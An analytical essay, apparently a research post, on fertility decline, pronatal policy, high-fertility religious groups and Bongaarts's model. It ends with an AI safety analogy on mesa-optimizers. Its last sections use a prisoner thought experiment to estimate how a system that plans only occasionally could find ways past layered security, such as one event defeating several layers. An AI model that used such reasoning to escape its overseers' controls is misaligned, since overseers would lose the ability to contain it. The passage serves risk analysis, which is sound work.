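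South Korea's rebound may also be largely due to timing. Many couples postponed their weddings during the pandemic, and few South Koreans have children outside marriage. Lee estimates that higher fertility among married women in their thirties added about 14,500 births in 2024, while a fall in the share of women who were married removed about 8,500. There are also more women in their early thirties than a few years ago, which raises the number of births but has little effect on the fertility rate. Lee thinks it is too early to call the rebound a lasting reversal. The OECD's *Korea's Unborn Future* describes a temporary after-effect of the pandemic as the most likely explanation, but says that shorter working hours and years of reforms for working parents may have started to change the trend.

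### What the payments changed

Hungarians did respond to the incentives, most visibly by getting married. Weddings rose from about 35,000 in 2010 to more than 72,000 in 2021, then fell to 50,000 in 2024. According to OSW, many couples who already lived together married to qualify for benefits, and the supply of such couples then ran out. In South Korea, marriages fell by 11.7% in September 2026, partly because couples were waiting for newlywed payments that start next year.

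Couples can bring a wedding forward more easily than they can have another child. One in five Hungarian couples who took the loans five years ago have had no children. The BBC interviewed a couple awaiting the result of their third round of IVF, who could owe up to 3.5 million forints in penalty interest if they are not expecting a child by November. Orbán lost power in April 2026, and the new government is reviewing what should happen to couples like them.

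Geruso and Spears doubt that pronatal policies such as Romania's ban do much for lifetime births. They also found that completed cohort fertility had fallen below 1.9 in 24 countries in their data, and that no later cohort in any of them had returned to 2.1 (quoted in *Can fertility return to replacement levels?*, 2026).

That test is demanding, however. A policy that raised lifetime births per woman from 1.5 to 1.7 would fail it, but after two generations, the newest generation would be 72% of the original size instead of 56%. Some evidence suggests that policies can have an effect almost this large. AEI's *Hungary's Fertility Outcomes Highlight Pro-Natal Policy Limitations* (2025) cites an estimate that Russia's "maternity capital", a grant worth about seven months of a typical family's income, added about 0.15 children per woman in the long run. Russia's annual fertility rate rose by almost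 0.5 between 2006 and 2015, so most of that rise was temporary or had other causes. Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* reports that a baby bonus in Australia increased births by 7% in the short term, though parents may only have had children earlier, not had more of them.

Lyman Stone is more optimistic, and in the Institute for Family Studies' *Is Hungary Experiencing a Policy-Induced Baby Boom?* he credited Hungary's policies with at least part of its early gains in fertility. The institute's research also attributes France's relatively high fertility to policies dating back to the 1920s. Hungary's rate might have fallen further without the payments. Even so, the evidence suggests that a generous programme produces a lasting gain of perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 children per woman. In a review cited by AEI, Melissa Kearney and Philip Levine find that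 money and housing have modest effects, and they attribute the wider decline to adults giving parenthood a lower priority.

### What pronatalists say they want

Governments and activists give several reasons for wanting more births. Orbán's reason was national: "We don't need numbers, we need Hungarian children." OSW traces this to an old fear that the nation will die out, and Hungary's 2011 constitution links support for families to the nation's survival. Other governments worry more about the economy, because fewer workers will have to support more pensioners.

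The organized movement in the United States talks more about civilization. Elon Musk, who has at least 14 children, wrote in 2022 that population collapse is "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming". Kevin Dolan organized the first NatalCon, a pronatalist conference, in Austin in 2023. The conference brings together religious conservatives, who mostly talk about marriage and faith, and people from the technology industry, some of whom are interested in genetic screening. Spears and Geruso (2023) make an academic version of the survival argument in *With a Whimper*, warning that a very small population would be more vulnerable to extinction, which would matter greatly to anyone who cares about the far future.

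None of these goals is inclusive genetic fitness. Because fitness is relative, someone who persuades strangers to have more children lowers their own fitness. A fitness maximizer would have many children and encourage everyone else to use contraception.

Malcolm and Simone Collins, the American couple who founded Pronatalist.org, come closer. Malcolm told the journalist Julia Black in 2022 that if each of their descendants had eight children for eleven generations, they would outnumber everyone now alive. The arithmetic is right, since $8^{11}$ is about 8.6 billion. But the Collinses also campaign for other families to have more children, say they want many different cultures to survive, and have invented holidays and religious traditions for their own children to pass on. They have used genetic tests to choose among their IVF embryos, but every embryo carries half of each parent's genes,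 so choosing the one with the best predicted health or intelligence does little to increase the number of copies of those genes. The Collinses seem to want their family culture to last as much as their genes.

### The Amish, the Hutterites and the Haredim

The Amish have no fertility target, but they have far more children than the couples who received Hungary's pronatal payments. They are a Christian group who live mostly in the rural United States and avoid much modern technology. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimates that their population grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to 411,000 in 2025, doubling about every 21 years. Amish women have at least five children on average, and few outsiders join, so nearly all of this growth comes from births.

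Two norms account for most of the high fertility of the Amish. Women usually marry in their early twenties, and their churches disapprove of contraception. The norm against contraception probably matters more. A couple who marry at 22 and use contraception can stop at two children by 26, whereas a couple who marry at 30 and never use it may still have four or five. Early marriage mainly gives couples who do not limit births more years to have children. Large families are also easier to live with because Amish children leave school after eighth grade and soon start to work, and grandparents usually live nearby.

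A community can have high fertility without couples deciding how many children to have. Amish farmers plan their planting and finances like other farmers, but they leave the number of children to God. The best test of how planning births affects fertility would be a group that stopped planning births but kept planning everything else. The Amish come close, but they are an imperfect test because their communities also praise large families.

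The Hutterites, another Christian group, live in farming colonies in Canada and the northern United States and hold their property in common. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer found in 1953 that Hutterite women past childbearing had borne an average of more than ten children, one of the highest figures ever recorded. Since then the average has probably halved. Women now marry later, and Katherine White reported in 2002 that women in one colony were using birth control. Colonies traditionally divide when they grow to around 150 people, and land for a new colony is expensive, so Hutterites may also have had an economic reason for smaller families.

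Haredi Jews, often called ultra-Orthodox, number about 1.4 million in Israel, about one Israeli in seven, and their population is growing by about 4% a year. They marry in their early twenties, often through matchmakers, and many couples ask a rabbi before using contraception. Their total fertility rate was about 7.5 in the early 2000s and has since fallen to about 6.5.

Cuts to child subsidies may explain part of that fall. Alma Cohen, Rajeev Dehejia and Dmitri Romanov studied changes in Israel's child subsidies between 1999 and 2005, including large cuts, and found that women had fewer children when the subsidy for an additional child was lower. This was true even of Haredi women, whose norms discourage family planning. Some Haredi couples therefore seem to weigh the cost of another child, though their norms still lead them to have several more children than most other Israelis.

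About 15% of Amish children choose not to join the church as adults, and the strictest Amish groups tend to lose fewer than the more liberal ones. A similar share of people raised in Haredi families leave. Some young Hutterites leave as well, though many later return. These losses are small compared with the number of births. If each couple has five children and 15% of them leave, the next generation still has 4.25 members for every two in this one.

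### Whether selection will bring large families back

Where contraception is available, people who want several children, or who reject contraception, leave more descendants than people who want sex but not children. If their children share these attitudes, average fertility should rise.

The size of this effect depends on how strongly family size runs in families. Let $\bar n$ be the average number of children per woman and $\sigma^2$ its variance. If half of women have one child and half have three, the average is two, but three quarters of the children grow up in families of three. The average child therefore comes from a family of 2.5, which is $\sigma^2/\bar n$ more than the average woman has. If people inherit a fraction $b$ of such differences, the average in the next generation is

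$$\bar n' = \bar n + b\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\bar n}$$

With an average of 1.6 children and a standard deviation of 1.3, an inherited fraction of 0.1 adds about 0.1 children per generation. Fertility would take about five generations, or 140 years, to get back to 2.1 at that pace. With a fraction of 0.2, it would take about 70 years.

Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated in 2015 that common genetic variants explain about 10% of the variation in how many children British and Dutch women have, which suggests the slower pace. Families pass on values as well as genes, so parents and children may resemble each other in family size more than genes alone would predict. The United Nations assumes that fertility in rich countries settles at a long-term average. In 2019 the economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page replaced that assumption with a model in which fertility is inherited. In their projections,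 fertility in those countries rises again and the world's population grows larger than the UN expects.

Their result depends on the inherited difference lasting. Genetic gains can accumulate over generations, but if children copy only a fraction of their parents' family size and otherwise follow a national norm, the gain levels off quickly, at about a quarter of a child for $b=0.2$ in the example above.

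Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist reached a similarly mixed conclusion in 2014. In their model, resemblance between parents and children eventually raises fertility, but new low-fertility lifestyles can hold it down as long as they keep appearing and spreading. History gives this some support. In Quebec, women had about four children each in the late 1950s and fewer than two by the early 1970s, much too fast a drop for genes to have played a part. The French began limiting births about nine generations ago, and their fertility rate is still only about 1.6, though that is among the highest in the European Union.

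Culture can also change which genes selection favours. In 2017 Tropf and colleagues compared seven groups from different countries and periods, and found that up to 75% of the genetic influence on number of children disappeared when they pooled the groups. Genes that go with large families in one setting often don't in another, so selection may start again whenever customs change. Genes can also be linked to family size through traits other than wanting children. Augustine Kong and colleagues found that variants associated with longer education became slightly rarer in Iceland over the twentieth century because people who carried them had fewer children.

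A community that keeps most of its children as members could raise fertility faster than this. Suppose 1% of a population has five children per couple and keeps 85% of them, while everyone else, including those who leave, has 1.5 per couple. After three generations the group makes up 18% of the population, and average fertility has passed 2.1. After five generations it makes up 55%. But such a group grows only if the number of children per couple multiplied by the share who stay is more than about two. It would stop growing if it kept only 40% of its children, or if it kept 85% but had only 2.3 per couple.

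The Hutterites show that such norms can weaken within a few decades, and a group's growth could also weaken them. A group that makes up half the country can't all farm, so more of its members would have to take jobs that require long schooling. More generally, Samuel Arenberg and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that inherited fertility does not guarantee growth unless some group stays above replacement and keeps enough of its children.

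People who leave these communities also take their genes with them. Robert Rowthorn modelled this in 2011, assuming that fertility depends only on culture but that genes make some people more inclined to religion. In his model, these genes spread even when many people leave, as long as religious people keep having more children and mostly marry each other. The descendants of those who leave would then be somewhat more inclined to religion, but not necessarily to having large families.

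So fertility could rebound, but the timing depends mostly on whether a few communities can keep their customs and retain their children as members. Selection would favour people who enjoy raising children, or who accept a rule against contraception, because those traits now go with more descendants. Both traits are proxies for fitness, as the sex drive was, so a rebound would not give people the goal of spreading their genes. Men in such a population might be devoted fathers of six and still donate sperm only if paid, even though donating would give them more descendants.

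## What the cases share, and how much of the divergence is planned

The cases differ in who plans and in whether the planning raises or lowers fitness. Effects in the table are in children per woman unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Who plans | Drive or norm at work | Fitness | Size of the effect | When the means disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayflies on asphalt | Nobody | Attraction to polarized light | Down | All eggs lost | Almost none land on a matt surface |
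| Sweet and fatty food | Mostly manufacturers | Appetite | Slightly down | Perhaps 0.1–0.3 fewer per obese woman | People eat about 500 kilocalories a day less |
| France, 1760–1800 | Couples | Weaker Church, norm of smaller families | Probably down | About 1 fewer | Withdrawal needs no supplies |
| Romania under the ban | Couples, against the state | Wish for about two children | Down | The ban added a few tenths | Births jump, then fall as couples find substitutes |
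| Rural Burkina Faso | Couples | Wish for about six children | Little change | No clear effect of free contraception | Nobody tried this |
| Fertility treatment | Couples and clinics | Wish for a child to raise | Up | 0.04 more | Some couples stay childless |
| Sperm donation | Mostly sperm banks | Money, wish to help | Up | At least 197 children for one man | One banned donor went to foreign clinics |
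| Pronatal payments | Governments and couples | Wish for a family | Up | 0.1–0.2 more | Births fell after subsidy cuts in Israel |
| The Amish | Nobody plans the number | Norm against contraception | Up | At least 5 in all | There is nothing to remove |

The amount of planning poorly predicts its effect, as fertility treatment and the Amish show. Planning makes more difference when there is an obstacle. Unlike a mayfly, Romanian couples and the banned Dutch donor looked for substitutes.

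Measured by number of children, the largest human effects come from limiting births or choosing not to. Estimating how much planning contributes to the divergence therefore means estimating how many births couples prevent on purpose.

### Bongaarts's model

In 1956 the sociologists Kingsley Davis and Judith Blake pointed out that any social influence on fertility, such as schooling or religion, has to act through something closer to conception and birth. It may change when women marry, for example, or whether they use contraception. Bongaarts (2015), in *Modeling the fertility impact of the proximate determinants*, updated a model he had developed in the late 1970s, which uses the four such factors that matter most:

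$$\text{TFR} = C_m \times C_c \times C_a \times C_i \times \text{TF}$$

TFR is the total fertility rate. TF is total fecundity, the roughly 15.3 births a woman would have if she had a partner throughout her fertile years and never breastfed, used contraception or had an abortion. Without breastfeeding, a new birth comes roughly every 20 months: 1.5 months before ovulation returns, 7.5 months to conceive, an average of 2 months lost to miscarriages and 9 months of pregnancy. Fifteen births at that pace take 25 years.

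Each index is between 0 and 1, and a lower number means the factor prevents more births. $C_m$ is for marriage, or in the newer version for any sexual exposure, and equals 1 if every woman has a partner. $C_c$ is for contraception, $C_a$ for abortion, and $C_i$ for the infertile months after a birth, which breastfeeding and abstinence prolong. An abortion prevents less than one birth on average, because a woman can conceive again sooner than after a birth.

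The original formulas for contraception and infertility after birth are

$$C_c = 1 - 1.08\,u\,e, \qquad C_i = \frac{20}{18.5 + i}$$

where $u$ is the share of married women using contraception, $e$ is its average effectiveness and $i$ is the average number of infertile months after a birth. The factor 1.08 is there because some of the women who don't use contraception are infertile anyway.

Guarneri (2010), in *A Classic Model in a Low Fertility Context*, applied the model to South Korea in the 2000s. About 80% of married women there used contraception that was about 92% effective, so $C_c$ was only 0.197. Mothers breastfed for three months on average, which delays the return of fertility very little, and $C_i$ was 0.947. With her figures for marriage and abortion, the model gives

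$$15.3 \times 0.714 \times 0.197 \times 0.711 \times 0.947 \approx 1.45$$

births per woman. The observed rate was 1.17.

### Dividing up the missing births

The four factors together remove almost 14 of the 15.3 births. Contraception's share of that reduction depends on the order in which the factors are applied. If contraception is applied first, it lowers the total from 15.3 to 3.0, which is 89% of the reduction. If it is applied last, it accounts for only 43%, because the other three factors have already lowered the total to 7.4.

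Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn the multiplication into a sum, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. The course notes *Proximate Determinants* (2017) recommend a logarithmic scale for this reason. Contraception's share is then

$$\frac{\ln C_c}{\ln C_m + \ln C_c + \ln C_a + \ln C_i} = \frac{-1.62}{-2.36} \approx 69\%$$

That share is probably too high, because Guarneri's marriage index seems to contain a mistake. The index rose from 0.58 in 1970 to 0.71 in the 2000s, which would mean that marriage patterns were preventing fewer births, even though South Koreans were marrying later. Guarneri calls this surprising. She probably weighted each age group by the birth rate of all women, but the formula requires the birth rate of married women. Dividing her rates by the share of women married at each age gives an index of about 0.40. The model then predicts 0.81 births, which is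 too low rather than too high, and contraception's share falls to 55%.

The table below gives the same calculation for other populations. The figures for South Korea in 1960 and the United States come from the indices in the course notes, and those for India come from *Key drivers of fertility levels and differentials in India* (Singh, Shekhar and colleagues, 2022).

| Population | Total fertility rate | Marriage | Contraception | Abortion | Infertility after birth |
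|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1960 | 6.1 | 34% | 3% | 3% | 60% |
| South Korea, 2000s, as published | 1.2 | 14% | 69% | 14% | 2% |
| South Korea, 2000s, recalculated | 1.2 | 31% | 55% | 12% | 2% |
| United States, 1973 | 1.7 | 26% | 69% | 2% | 3% |
| India, 2015–16 | 2.2 | 36% | 24% | 23% | 16% |
| Sikkim (Indian state), 2015–16 | 1.2 | 38% | 15% | 30% | 18% |

Women in Sikkim had as few children as women in South Korea, but contraception accounts for only 15% of the reduction there. Abortion accounts for twice as much, although Singh and colleagues had to estimate Sikkim's abortion rate from regional data. Another exception is a district of Beijing in 1982. The indices in *Proximate Determinants of Fertility and Policy Implications in Beijing*, by Chen, Rochat and colleagues, attribute about 42% of the reduction there to non-marriage and about 38% to contraception. The model gives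 the district a fertility rate of 0.75, but the observed rate was 1.24.

Errors of this size matter most where fertility is low. In 36 developing countries, Bongaarts's revised model typically missed the observed rate by about 0.6 births, which is a tenth of a rate of six but half of a rate of 1.2. Total fecundity also varies between countries in Bongaarts's estimates, from 10.8 in Nepal to 19.2 in Zambia. Bongaarts calculates it by dividing each country's observed rate by the four indices, so any error in the indices also affects the result. Singh and colleagues use 10.9 for India, while a 2026 study, *Marriage, contraception, and fertility decline in Egypt*, keeps the conventional 15.3. The choice doesn't affect the percentages in the table, which depend only on the indices.

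### Why contraception's share isn't planning's share

The model behind the 55% or 69% for South Korea divides up the missing births as they stand. It doesn't predict what would happen if one method disappeared, so neither figure can be treated as the part of the decline that people planned. Setting $C_c$ to 1 in Guarneri's calculation raises births from 1.45 to 7.4, but this assumes that couples who lost their contraceptives would not have more abortions, marry later or turn to withdrawal. Romanian couples, however, did find substitutes.

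People also switch methods of avoiding births when nobody forces them to. Bearak, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Undesired Births, Contraception, and Abortion Before and After the Cairo Consensus*, estimated how many births each year follow pregnancies that women did not want at the time. Between the early 1990s and the early 2020s, women in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand who wanted to avoid pregnancy came to rely more on contraception and less on abortion. The share using modern contraception rose from 71% to 81%, while the number of abortions for every undesired birth fell from 3.1 to 1.2. The rate of undesired births among these women hardly changed, going from 22 to 20 per thousand a year.

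Bearak and colleagues calculate that the global rate of undesired births would now be 36% higher if contraceptive use had stayed at its early-1990s level, and 58% higher if the share of undesired pregnancies ending in abortion had not changed. Each calculation changes one factor and holds the rest fixed. Bearak and colleagues call the results descriptive, not causal.

As in France, births in Japan and Albania fell before the pill arrived. Japan did not legalize the pill until 1999, decades after its birth rate began to fall. In Albania, fertility dropped sharply between 1960 and 1990, although contraception became legal there only in 1992. *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?* concludes that contraception is often a means of lowering fertility rather than the main cause of the decline.

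Another objection, from Ortega and Sánchez Páez (2020) in *The Proximate Determinants of Fertility*, is that the model infers contraception's effect from the number of users and from outside estimates of how well each method works, mostly from the US in the 1970s. They propose comparing the pregnancy rates of fertile women who do and don't use contraception. This would show where people use contraceptives less effectively than the model assumes. But it would not fully isolate contraception's effect, because the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how often they have sex.

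Not every contraceptive user is currently carrying out a plan. Some women tell interviewers that they want a child within the next nine months even though they are using contraception, according to research that Bearak and colleagues cite. They may be about to stop, or be following a habit or a partner's wishes. Some methods need a decision only once. In Guarneri's data for 2008, 24% of married South Korean women had been sterilized and another 13% had a husband who had been, so sterilization made up nearly half of all contraceptive use. A woman who had the operation at 32 doesn't need to think about pregnancy at 38. It still makes sense to attribute the births she avoids to planning if she compared the consequences beforehand, but less so if she had the operation because her doctor and her mother-in-law expected it.

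The other indices contain some planning too. One woman may marry late because she wants to finish her training first, and another because nobody in her circle marries before 30. Both lower the marriage index by the same amount, and neither has to be thinking about family size. This matters particularly in East Asia. *The increasing importance of changes in nuptiality* argues that governments there have tried to raise births by concentrating on married couples and have overlooked the growing number of people who marry late or not at all.

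Planning can also lead to unplanned outcomes, as when couples delay parenthood too long. Pareliussen notes in a paper for the OECD that South Korean women have far fewer children than they say they would like.

### Pregnancies that nobody planned

Even where contraception is common, a lot of reproduction is unplanned. In the United States in 2019, 42% of pregnancies among women aged 15 to 44 were unintended (35.7 of 85.6 per thousand women), according to CDC's *U.S. Pregnancy Rates Drop During Last Decade* (2023). Worldwide, about 48% of pregnancies are unintended, and 61% of those end in abortion, according to *PROTOCOL*, a plan for a review of research on abortion and mental health.

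Unintended pregnancies account for a smaller share of births than of all pregnancies because many end in abortion. Of 100 pregnancies worldwide, about 48 are unintended, and 29 of these end in abortion. That leaves 19 unintended pregnancies and 52 intended ones, so about 27% of births should follow an unintended pregnancy if miscarriages are equally common in both groups. The figure is similar in the United States, where 25.5% of women who had recently given birth said in 2021 that they had wanted to become pregnant later or not at all, according to America's Health Rankings.

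These surveys ask women to look back and put each pregnancy into one of a few categories, which don't fit women who were unsure very well. A pregnancy can also be unplanned but welcome. But mothers may be reluctant to call a child unwanted, as the Romanian surveys suggested. The figures are fair evidence that unplanned births are common, but the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

Comparing countries by unintended pregnancies per woman can also mislead, because a woman who wants to be pregnant can't have an unintended pregnancy. *Unintended pregnancy and gender inequality worldwide* argues for counting only women who want to avoid pregnancy. Bearak and colleagues do this for births, and find about 20 undesired births per thousand such women each year in the region that includes Europe and North America, and 103 in sub-Saharan Africa.

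In the richer region, then, 98% of such women get through a given year without an undesired birth. Over 25 years of trying to avoid pregnancy, though, a woman would have an average of 0.5 undesired births at the richer region's rate and about 2.6 at the poorer region's. This calculation is rough, because the risk falls with age and differs a lot between women, but it suggests why people in rich countries can plan imperfectly and still have small families.

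Unplanned births also keep fertility higher than it would be if everyone's plans worked. The American total fertility rate was 1.60 in 2024, a record low, according to the CDC. If a quarter of that year's births had not happened, it would have been 1.2. The effect on lifetime births would be smaller, because many of the women who had unplanned births wanted a child later and would presumably have had one.

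Part of the recent decline in births may be due to people carrying out their plans more successfully. The economist Kasey Buckles and her colleagues found that a drop in unintended births accounts for more than a third of the fall in American births after 2007 (Medical Xpress, 2019). About one in five women born in 1976 had a child outside marriage as a teenager, compared with one in 13 of those born in the late 1990s. The Guttmacher Institute (2023) likewise concludes that the overall drop in American pregnancies between 2009 and 2015 was probably due to fewer pregnancies that women described as too soon or unwanted. Neither result shows that women planned more carefully, since teenagers may also have had less sex. But American births could fall a good deal further even if no one wanted fewer children.

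### Measured against natural fertility

South Korea's fertility in 1960 is a good guide to how many children women in this now low-fertility country would have if nobody limited births. Couples there hardly used contraception or abortion in 1960, and women had an average of 6.1 children. Chad in 2004 was similar, with a contraception index of 0.98 and a fertility rate of 6.3. Both rates are close to natural fertility.

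Since 1960, South Korean women have also come to marry later, which lowers births, and to breastfeed for a much shorter time, which by itself would have raised births by about 70%. If we remove contraception and abortion from the model for the 2000s but leave marriage and breastfeeding unchanged, it gives 5.8 births per woman with the recalculated marriage index and 10.3 with Guarneri's. Six therefore seems a reasonable and cautious estimate.

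On that estimate, deliberate limitation prevents nearly five births per South Korean woman. Comparing the Amish with other Americans gives a lower figure of at least three and a half, and is arguably better evidence because both groups live in the same country at the same time. But some of that difference exists because the Amish want large families. In rich countries today, deliberate limitation seems to prevent about three to five births per woman.

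The French villagers' reduction of about one child and the lifetime effect of the Romanian ban were both much smaller, but neither contradicts the estimate. The French had only begun to limit births, and Romanian couples kept limiting them after the government took away the usual means.

Overeating, by comparison, reduces births by a fraction of a child, even for an obese woman. So if natural fertility is the baseline, nearly all of the divergence in human births depends on planning. This is partly true by definition, since natural fertility means fertility without deliberate limits on births. Planning is also not the only cause, because people must want small families too.

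### Measured against what is possible

Natural fertility is a low standard, since nobody in South Korea in 1960 was having as many children as possible. A woman with 1.2 children has about 14 fewer than the total fecundity of 15.3. Planned limitation accounts for roughly five of those missing births, or 35%. Most of the rest is the gap between 15 births and six, which existed before couples limited births and came mainly from long breastfeeding and years without a husband.

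The best number of births for fitness is presumably well above six, since in Sweden estimated fitness rose with every additional child, and Hutterite women once averaged more than ten. It is probably below fifteen, because pregnancies that close together are hard on mothers and babies.

Modern technology raises the maximum number of children much further for men. One Danish sperm donor has at least 197. A man with 1.2 children has about 196 fewer, and the five births that he and his partner prevented account for 2.5% of that gap. If the comparison is with the Dutch donor who has 550 or more children, they account for less than 1%.

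That standard makes sense only for one man at a time. Every child has one father and one mother, so if all men tried to have 197 children, the average man would still have about as many as the average woman. Most men would find no clinic that needed them as donors. But the opportunity still counts for one man, and few others want it at present. A woman's maximum is lower unless she is rich, since five extra children through surrogates at $200,000 each would cost a million dollars.

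Nearly all of this larger gap is an opportunity that people don't pursue. Planning didn't create it, in the sense that taking away people's foresight would not close it. A man who never planned anything might have six children, but he would not arrange to have 197. Closing the gap would require people to plan for fitness. They can already look ahead, compare options and put up with inconvenience for years, but they use these abilities for careers, houses and the children they want.

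The planned share of the divergence can therefore be close to 100%, about a third or under 3%, even though planning prevents the same five births in each case. Without planning, the South Korean couple would have about six children. If they instead planned to have as many descendants as possible, they could marry at 20, bottle-feed every baby and go to a fertility clinic when conception became difficult, and they would probably have more than six.

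## Whether a small share of planning means a small risk

Most of what people do on an ordinary day takes little planning, yet planned limits on births in rich countries seem to prevent about three to five births per woman. If so little planning can have such a large effect, a learned system that seldom plans may not be much safer than one that plans all the time. On the competing view, graded risk, a system is more dangerous the more it optimizes. Knowing how little people plan helps in judging between the two views.

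### Habit in an ordinary week

Wendy Wood and colleagues estimated in 2002 that around half of people's everyday behaviour is automatic. In *How habitual is everyday life?* (2025), Rebar, Vincent and colleagues asked 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week what they were doing and how far it was habitual or intentional. Habit had prompted 65% of the behaviours and helped people carry out 88%. For example, someone may think hard about whether to visit a friend, then drive there without thinking about the pedals.

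People also reported that 76% of their behaviour was in line with their intentions. Since 65% and 76% add up to 141%, at least 41% of the behaviours must have been both habitual and intended. A habit can therefore be part of a plan. For example, a woman who decided years ago to take the pill may now take it every morning without thinking, and it still prevents the pregnancies she wanted to avoid.

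The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe the same participants. The researchers recruited them through social media, and 71% were women. At each prompt, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had decided on their current activity "automatically" and "without thinking". The average rating was 4.34, close to the middle, so the share that counts as habitual probably depends a lot on where the researchers drew the line. People may also misjudge whether they thought about something. And 42 prompts in a week will mostly come while people are eating, working or watching television, and almost never while someone is having a contraceptive implant fitted.

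More than two-thirds of the variation in habit strength came from differences between moments in the same person's week. For example, people acted slightly more out of habit when they were sleepier than usual. This makes it hard to assign a fixed share of planning to even one person.

### Planning in a two-step choice

Laboratory tasks can detect planning without asking people about it. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes the best-known one, in which 17 people played 201 rounds of two choices each. They first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to one coloured screen 70% of the time and to a second screen 30% of the time, and the other symbol had the reverse odds. On the screen they reached, they chose again and might win money. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

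Habit and planning lead to different choices after a less common transition. Suppose symbol A usually leads to a pink screen and symbol B to a blue one. Someone picks A, lands on blue by chance and wins. Habit strengthens whatever she did before the reward, so it should make her pick A again. Planning should favor B, because blue is now more attractive and B is more likely to lead there. A win that raises her estimate of the blue screen by 10 pence raises the expected value of B by 7 pence and that of A by only 3.

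Daw and colleagues fitted people's choices with a weighted average of the two methods:

$$Q(a) = w\,Q_{\text{plan}}(a) + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{habit}}(a)$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value a person places on first choice $a$, and $w$ is the weight of planning. The median weight was 39%, which leaves 61% for habit, but people varied widely. In this model planning and habit both affect every first choice, so the figure doesn't mean that people planned 39% of their choices.

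How much people plan in this task also depends on what they know about it. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, simplified the task and did not tell 67 healthy volunteers how their choices led to rewards. After three sessions of 300 rounds, only ten showed clear signs of planning. Yet in the first session, the volunteers already pressed the next key faster after a common transition than after a rare one (0.40 seconds against 0.51). So they had learned something about the task that most of them did not use when making their choices.

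The researchers then explained the task to 41 of the volunteers who weren't planning, and 21 of them began to plan. Of 16 who got no explanation, only one did.

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people given more detailed instructions mostly planned, with little or no simple habit learning. They had originally wanted to study habits, but they recall in Springer Nature Communities' *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that all evidence of habit learning disappeared after they rewrote the instructions as a story because participants seemed confused. Their explanation is that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can look as if they are relying partly on habit.

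That may be true of earlier experiments, in which people received instructions but could have misunderstood them, but it is a worse explanation for the volunteers who received none. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues tested three models of planners with mistaken beliefs, and all three fitted the volunteers' choices less well than a model of simple habit did.

People also seem to plan more where it is useful. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports that the demands of the environment guide how much people rely on planning. A low share of planning in one setting is therefore weak evidence of a low share in another. A single explanation can also raise the share. Francis Place, for example, had fathered 15 children before a colleague told him about contraceptive sponges.

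### The three prisoners

In the discussion under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett argued that human decisions rely mostly on heuristics. Suppose someone could do a million different things this evening, and habits and feelings bring four of them to mind. Narrowing a million options to four takes about 18 bits of optimization, and picking one of the four takes two. Heuristics then account for 90% of the optimization, but the choice among the remaining four could still determine whether a couple has another child.

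One commenter objected that deliberate choices keep training the heuristics. If so, those choices may matter most in the long run even when most immediate decisions come from heuristics.

Another asked whether it mattered for safety that a system optimizes explicitly only some of the time, like a person working out how to get out of debt. Barnett replied that very little human optimization is explicit, and that describing people by a single objective leads to predictable errors. He argued that anyone trying to keep humans aligned with genetic fitness would need a much more detailed model of how people make decisions.

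The commenter answered with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks about escaping in every free moment. Carol would walk out if she came across an open door, but she spends her days reading, working and talking to people. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day. He spends about half an hour, in scattered moments, watching the guards and exploring the grounds, and another half hour before bed thinking hard about how to get out.

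Bob is much more like Carol as a person, and Alice is barely believable, but to someone designing the prison, Bob is more like Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security that each work 90% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that Carol finds all five open is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. Alice and Bob can instead look for one event that defeats several layers together, such as a fire alarm that unlocks the doors. Alice will find a good plan sooner, but the commenter considers this a difference of degree and concludes that a system can be dangerous if explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains any appreciable part of its behaviour.

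Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the argument for risk doesn't depend on the definition of a mesa-optimizer. He said the danger is that a system's capabilities might generalize to new situations while its objective does not. He defines the objective using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had goals because that predicts its behaviour well. Bob counts as dangerous on this definition, so Shah thought that Barnett and the commenter didn't really disagree.

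Shah still thought the definition mattered, because it affects which solutions people try. If every dangerous system stored its objective in one place, researchers could try to find that objective inside the network and check it. He doubted that this would work for a system like Bob. A writer who called the 2019 paper "our paper" was also happy to drop the claim that such agents are well described as optimizers and keep only the claim that their goals generally differ from the reward.

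### How much an hour a day slows Bob down

We can put rough numbers on the difference between Alice and Bob. Suppose each hour of planning has a probability $p$ of producing a successful escape, independently of the other hours. The chance of having escaped after $n$ hours is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$, this reaches one half after about 693 hours. Alice, who plans for 16 hours a day, gets there in 43 days, and Bob gets there in 693 days. Suppose Carol has a one in 100,000 chance each day of finding every door open.

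| Prisoner | Planning per day | Even chance of escape after | Escaped within 30 days | Within a year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 16 hours | 43 days | 38% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| Bob | 1 hour | 693 days | 3% | 31% | 84% |
| Carol | None | 190 years | 0.03% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Whether Bob is "almost as dangerous" as Alice depends on how long he will be in prison. Given enough time, both almost certainly escape, and Bob's small share of planning mainly delays him. Over a month, though, he is only about a thirteenth as likely to escape as Alice, so treating risk as graded is nearly right for short periods.

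The number of planners matters too. If seven hundred prisoners each planned for an hour a day and shared any plan that worked, they would have an even chance of finding one on the first day.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The numbers are based on the assumption that planning can stop and start without loss. Alice can finish a plan that needs three unbroken hours of work, but Bob can't unless he can keep notes and pick up where he left off. Contraception requires even less continuous effort, since a single decision to have an implant fitted can prevent pregnancy for years.

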